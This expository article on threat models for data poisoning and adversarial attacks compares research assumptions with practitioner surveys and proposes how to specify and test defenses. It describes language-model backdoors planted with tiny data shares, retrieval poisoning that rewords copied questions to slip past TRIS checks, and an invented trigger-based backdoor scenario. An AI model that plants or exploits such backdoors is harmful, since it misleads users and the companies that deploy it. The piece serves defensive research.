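No company can prepare for every attacker, and researchers disagree about which ones a defense should withstand. The 2019 testing guide by Carlini and colleagues accepts only tests in which the attacker knows the defense. But Suciu and colleagues warn that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to deployed systems. A test that gives the attacker everything also can't measure the value of a simple protection, such as keeping some features secret.

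### Realistic attackers aren't always weaker

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that more than fifty papers on defending trained models against altered inputs assumed much the same attacker, who starts from an ordinary input and may change it only slightly, supposedly so that nobody will notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to work this way and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over.

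Those papers often assumed that the attacker knew too much, and they also put too many limits on what the attacker could change. A malware author, for example, can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the usual limit on how far each pixel could change. When the attacker could change the background without limit, the classifier got every image wrong. An even simpler attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model.

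Defenses also have a cost when nobody attacks. Suppose a filter lowers a detector's accuracy by $c$ points on clean data and saves $g$ points when somebody has poisoned the data. If attackers poison a share $p$ of training runs, the filter raises average accuracy only if

$$p>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

A filter that lowers accuracy by 1 point on clean runs and raises it by 20 on poisoned runs breaks even when attackers poison about 4.8 percent of runs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for altered images, in which one defended classifier beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1 percent of the time. But these calculations treat all mistakes as equally harmful. One piece of malware that gets through a backdoor may harm a security company's customers more than hundreds of ordinary errors.

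### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers weigh costs against benefits and that a threat model should estimate both. Their evidence comes mainly from attacks on trained models, not from poisoning.

In one case study, Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that a commercial phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. They went through 4,600 of the 9,174 pages to find 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The attackers mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo or changing the style of its name. The researchers concede that they can't prove how anyone made these pages. Their sample also leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, since the detector would have confidently classified it as legitimate.

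Real systems are also more complicated than the single model in a typical experiment. Facebook first looks for automated activity, checks whether an account got its access legitimately, and compares the account's behavior with that of normal users. It then relies on models that judge the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which step led to the block.

Simple attacks can be very effective. In a 2020 malware competition, the best detector stopped 77 percent of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all their samples past every detector by hiding the malware inside other programs.

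A phishing competition the next year showed how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. The winning team of two fooled every detector with 320 queries but finished on day 42. The third-placed contestant needed 608 queries but worked alone and finished on day 12. A poisoning budget that counts only examples has the same weakness as a query count, because it ignores the time and skill that went into making them.

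Researchers rarely study the systems that these attackers face. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 percent considered only deep learning and 63 percent used images, while just 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20 percent experimented on real systems, and 27 percent didn't mention costs.

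There is less evidence about real poisoning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that both poisoning and attacks on finished models happen. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures, but their search terms were "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning", which might miss poisoning. A shortage of reports would be weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because a company may never notice a working backdoor.

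### How much of the data attackers can reach

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the attack budgets in research papers with answers from a survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023. Among the practitioners, 71.6 percent said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6 percent said the data was public. The table compares the share of data that attackers alter in published experiments with the share that practitioners take from public sources.

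| Share of training data | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

(About a fifth of the practitioners didn't answer. The last two figures are upper limits because the survey used different ranges from the papers.)

The survey concludes that research often assumes too powerful an attacker. The middle range is indeed popular with researchers and rare in practice. But an attacker can usually change much less data than a company takes from public sources, and a small share may be enough. The 2025 experiments with language models planted a backdoor using 0.00016 percent of the training data, so a company that takes only 1 percent of its data from public sources could still be vulnerable.

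The answers about access may also understate the risk. Among practitioners who said outsiders couldn't access their training data, 17.4 percent took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it before the company collected it. Almost half of all respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor. The survey relies on what practitioners know and are willing to report, and most of them worked for companies in Europe or North America.

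The gap between research and practice is even wider in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) note in *Back to the Drawing Board* that leading papers on attacks assume the attacker controls up to 25 percent of the devices, and papers on defenses assume up to 50 percent. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so 25 percent would be about 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost over $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 per device.

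Drawing on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 percent a realistic maximum for attackers who can only poison the data on a device, and 0.01 percent for attackers who break into the device and write its updates themselves. The table shows the model's accuracy at those levels when the server simply averages the updates.

| Data | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
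|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust", which is fair for poisoned data but not for false updates. Elsewhere they describe a fall in accuracy from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent as significant for a real service, and false updates did more damage than that on two of the three datasets. With defenses that need little computation, such as limiting the size of each update, accuracy usually fell by less than 1 point even when the attacker controlled 1 percent of the devices. The study covers only general losses of accuracy, so it doesn't show that the same defenses would stop a backdoor.

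These attackers control few devices, but they know the server's method for combining updates and design their attacks to get around it. A test can therefore limit the attacker's control to a realistic level and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Which secrets a defense may rely on

The remaining disagreement, about how much an attacker should be assumed to know, is fairly narrow. Apruzzese and colleagues published an exchange with a reviewer who accepted defenses designed for attackers who can only query a system, but objected to defenses that "only work because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing". Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that defenses should ideally withstand attackers who know everything. But they opposed rejecting a paper just because its attacker knows less, if such attackers are likely in practice.

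Undisclosed features are the hardest case. Hiding features greatly weakened StingRay's attack on the Drebin malware detector. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to publish its features and lose that protection, but features are hard to replace after a leak.

Using secret features as an extra obstacle therefore seems legitimate, as long as the defense's main claim doesn't depend on them. A tester can report the attacker's success with and without knowledge of the features. The difference is how much protection the company would lose if they leaked. The number of companies that rely on such secrets is unknown. The survey of 271 practitioners included a question about how secret their input encodings were, but the answers clustered around the middle of a 100-point scale and were too uninformative to use.

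Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, acknowledge that layers of undisclosed safeguards have protected users of language models. But they warn that such safeguards prevent rigorous, repeatable tests, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. A company could reduce this problem by disclosing its safeguards to a few trusted testers.

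### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that the problems studied in research on attacking and defending language models are less clearly defined than earlier ones, and harder to solve and evaluate. A tester can count an image classifier's wrong labels, but a poisoned language model might spread misinformation or give harmful advice, neither of which has a precise definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, which can bias the results. In the extreme case, a defense that blocks every answer the judge would object to gets a perfect score, even if the judge misses many harmful answers.

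Training in several stages also makes defenses harder to test. A tester who finds no backdoor after pretraining and fine-tuning doesn't know whether the defense worked or the fine-tuning removed the backdoor. To find out, the tester has to train another model on the same poisoned data without the defense. Measuring the attacker's advantage requires a third model, trained on clean data. Rando and colleagues consider such comparisons infeasible for leading models because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. The 2025 pretraining experiments were feasible because they used much smaller models.

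They recommend that a paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A vague definition of harm may be enough for the first purpose if the danger is obvious. For the second, they favor narrow problems that researchers can define formally. Some poisoning experiments already do this by counting a specific event, such as how often a model names Ronald Reagan as its favorite president.

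### Designing for one attacker and reporting several

Researchers can reconcile the two sides by designing a defense for the strongest attacker and also reporting how well it works against weaker ones. Apruzzese and colleagues praise an evaluation of this kind for FlowLens, a system that infers which websites people visit from their network traffic. Its designers first tested it against attackers who didn't know it existed, then gave the attackers more knowledge and control.

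No defense can withstand an attacker who can replace all the training data, so designers can't simply assume the strongest possible attacker. They first have to limit how much control they assume the attacker has, preferably using evidence about what real attackers can reach. Within that limit, they should assume that the attacker knows everything except a secret that the designers can replace. Some attackers will still be impossible to rank by strength, so the defense may have to withstand more than one.

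Reporting results for several grades of attacker also lets testers notice when a defense does better against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one, a warning sign that Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion". However, readers may remember only the most flattering figure.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, show how much the choice of grade can matter. Their defense protects language models that look up documents before answering a question. The attacker adds false documents to the collection and doesn't touch the training data. Each false document begins with a copy of the question, which makes the system more likely to retrieve it, followed by a false answer. TRIS has three checks:

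1. It uses a second model to group the retrieved documents by similarity, then keeps the largest group.
2. It removes documents whose opening words are too similar to the question.
3. It asks a language model to answer from memory and removes documents that strongly contradict the answer. This check is slow, so it is optional.

Bin Munir and colleagues define four levels of attacker but test only the lower two.

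| Level | What the attacker knows | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the defense | Yes |
| 1 | How the checks work, but not their settings | Yes |
| 2 | Also which model groups the documents | No |
| 3 | Also the thresholds and the language model's own answer | No |

On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, the attack succeeded 55 percent of the time without a defense. The first two checks reduced this to 3 percent at level 0. An attacker at level 1 knows to reword the copied question, which gets the document past the second check. Rewording barely reduced the documents' chance of being retrieved, and the reworded attack succeeded 45 percent of the time without a defense and 32 percent with the first two checks. Adding the third check lowered this to 15 percent but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

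The paper also tests what it calls a "white-box" attack, but this attacker knows only the retrieval model. Despite its name, the attack belongs at level 0 because the attacker knows nothing about TRIS.

Bin Munir and colleagues call the lack of tests at levels 2 and 3 the most important remaining limitation of their evaluation. The gap is especially serious because they published the name of the grouping model, the usual thresholds and the code. Anyone attacking a system with those settings is already at level 2 and knows much of what level 3 requires. The researchers suggest switching between grouping models and choosing the threshold at random for every question. This would replace the published settings with secrets that a company can change, but they haven't tested whether it works.

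### A worked specification

The following example shows what a more complete specification could look like. The company, the filter and all the numbers are invented.

Every three months, a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on 20,000 conversations written by outside contributors. Before training, another language model rates how suspicious each conversation is by answering five questions about it. The company draws these questions at random from a published list of 1,000 and removes every conversation whose average rating is above a fixed threshold.

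| Part of the specification | Setting |
|---|---|
| Public | Both models, the training code, the list of questions and the threshold |
| Secret and replaceable | The five questions and the training seed, which the company draws after submissions close and replaces for every run |
| Number | The attacker submits up to 200 conversations, including any that look harmless |
| Operation | The attacker can add conversations but can't change or delete others |
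| Labels | The attacker writes both the customer's messages and the replies |
| Stage | Fine-tuning only |
| Timing | Any time before submissions close |
| Feedback | The attacker can send each released model 10,000 queries but never learns which conversations the filter removed |
| Winning condition | When 1,000 test requests contain the trigger, the model gives the attacker's web address in at least 100 of its answers |
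| Cost without an attack | The filter removes at most 2% of conversations and lowers the model's test score by at most 1 point |
| Claim | No attacker within these limits has an advantage above 0.05 |

A simple text search can check the winning condition, so the tester doesn't need a language model as a judge. If the tester invents the web address, a model trained on clean data should almost never produce it, so the attacker's advantage nearly equals the chance of winning. The attacker can win even if the model behaves abnormally without the trigger, which makes winning easier. A filter that passes therefore also protects against attackers who need to keep the backdoor hidden.

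The tester can use the same control settings for four grades of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | What the company could conclude if attacks fail |
|---|---|
| Earlier attacks, but nothing about the filter | The filter may work on conversations collected before its publication |
| Everything public, plus similar conversations | It may also stop contributors who have read about it |
| Also all the clean conversations | It may still work after a leak of the training data |
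| Also the five questions and the seed | It may not need its secret at all |

The company's claim covers the first three grades. If attacks succeed only at the fourth, the filter depends on keeping the questions secret until training ends. That is acceptable under Kerckhoffs's principle because the company draws new questions each time.

The results of backdoor training can vary widely between random seeds, so a few runs aren't enough. Suppose a tester makes 59 runs of one attack, each with new questions and a new seed, and the attack never wins. If its true chance of winning were 5 percent or more, the probability of this result would be at most

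$$0.95^{59}\approx0.0485$$

The tester can therefore be about 95 percent confident that this attack succeeds less than 5 percent of the time. Testing one attack at all four grades would take 236 runs, which is feasible for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a large one. Even those runs would not establish the company's claim, which covers every attacker within the limits, because they test only one attack.

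NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, requires much less detail. It provides a common vocabulary, not rules for reporting experiments. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In those terms, the example involves a backdoor poisoning attack on a generative model by someone who controls part of the training data and can query the model.

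This classification leaves out the budget of 200 conversations, the rule against deleting other people's data, the secret that the company can replace, and the number of wrong answers that counts as a win. It would also label the attackers at the second and third grades gray-box, although one has all the clean conversations and the other has none. NIST does cite the FAIL model as a way to classify gray-box attackers more finely. An author could use NIST's terms to say what kind of attack a filter is meant to stop, but another researcher would need the settings in the specification to repeat the test.
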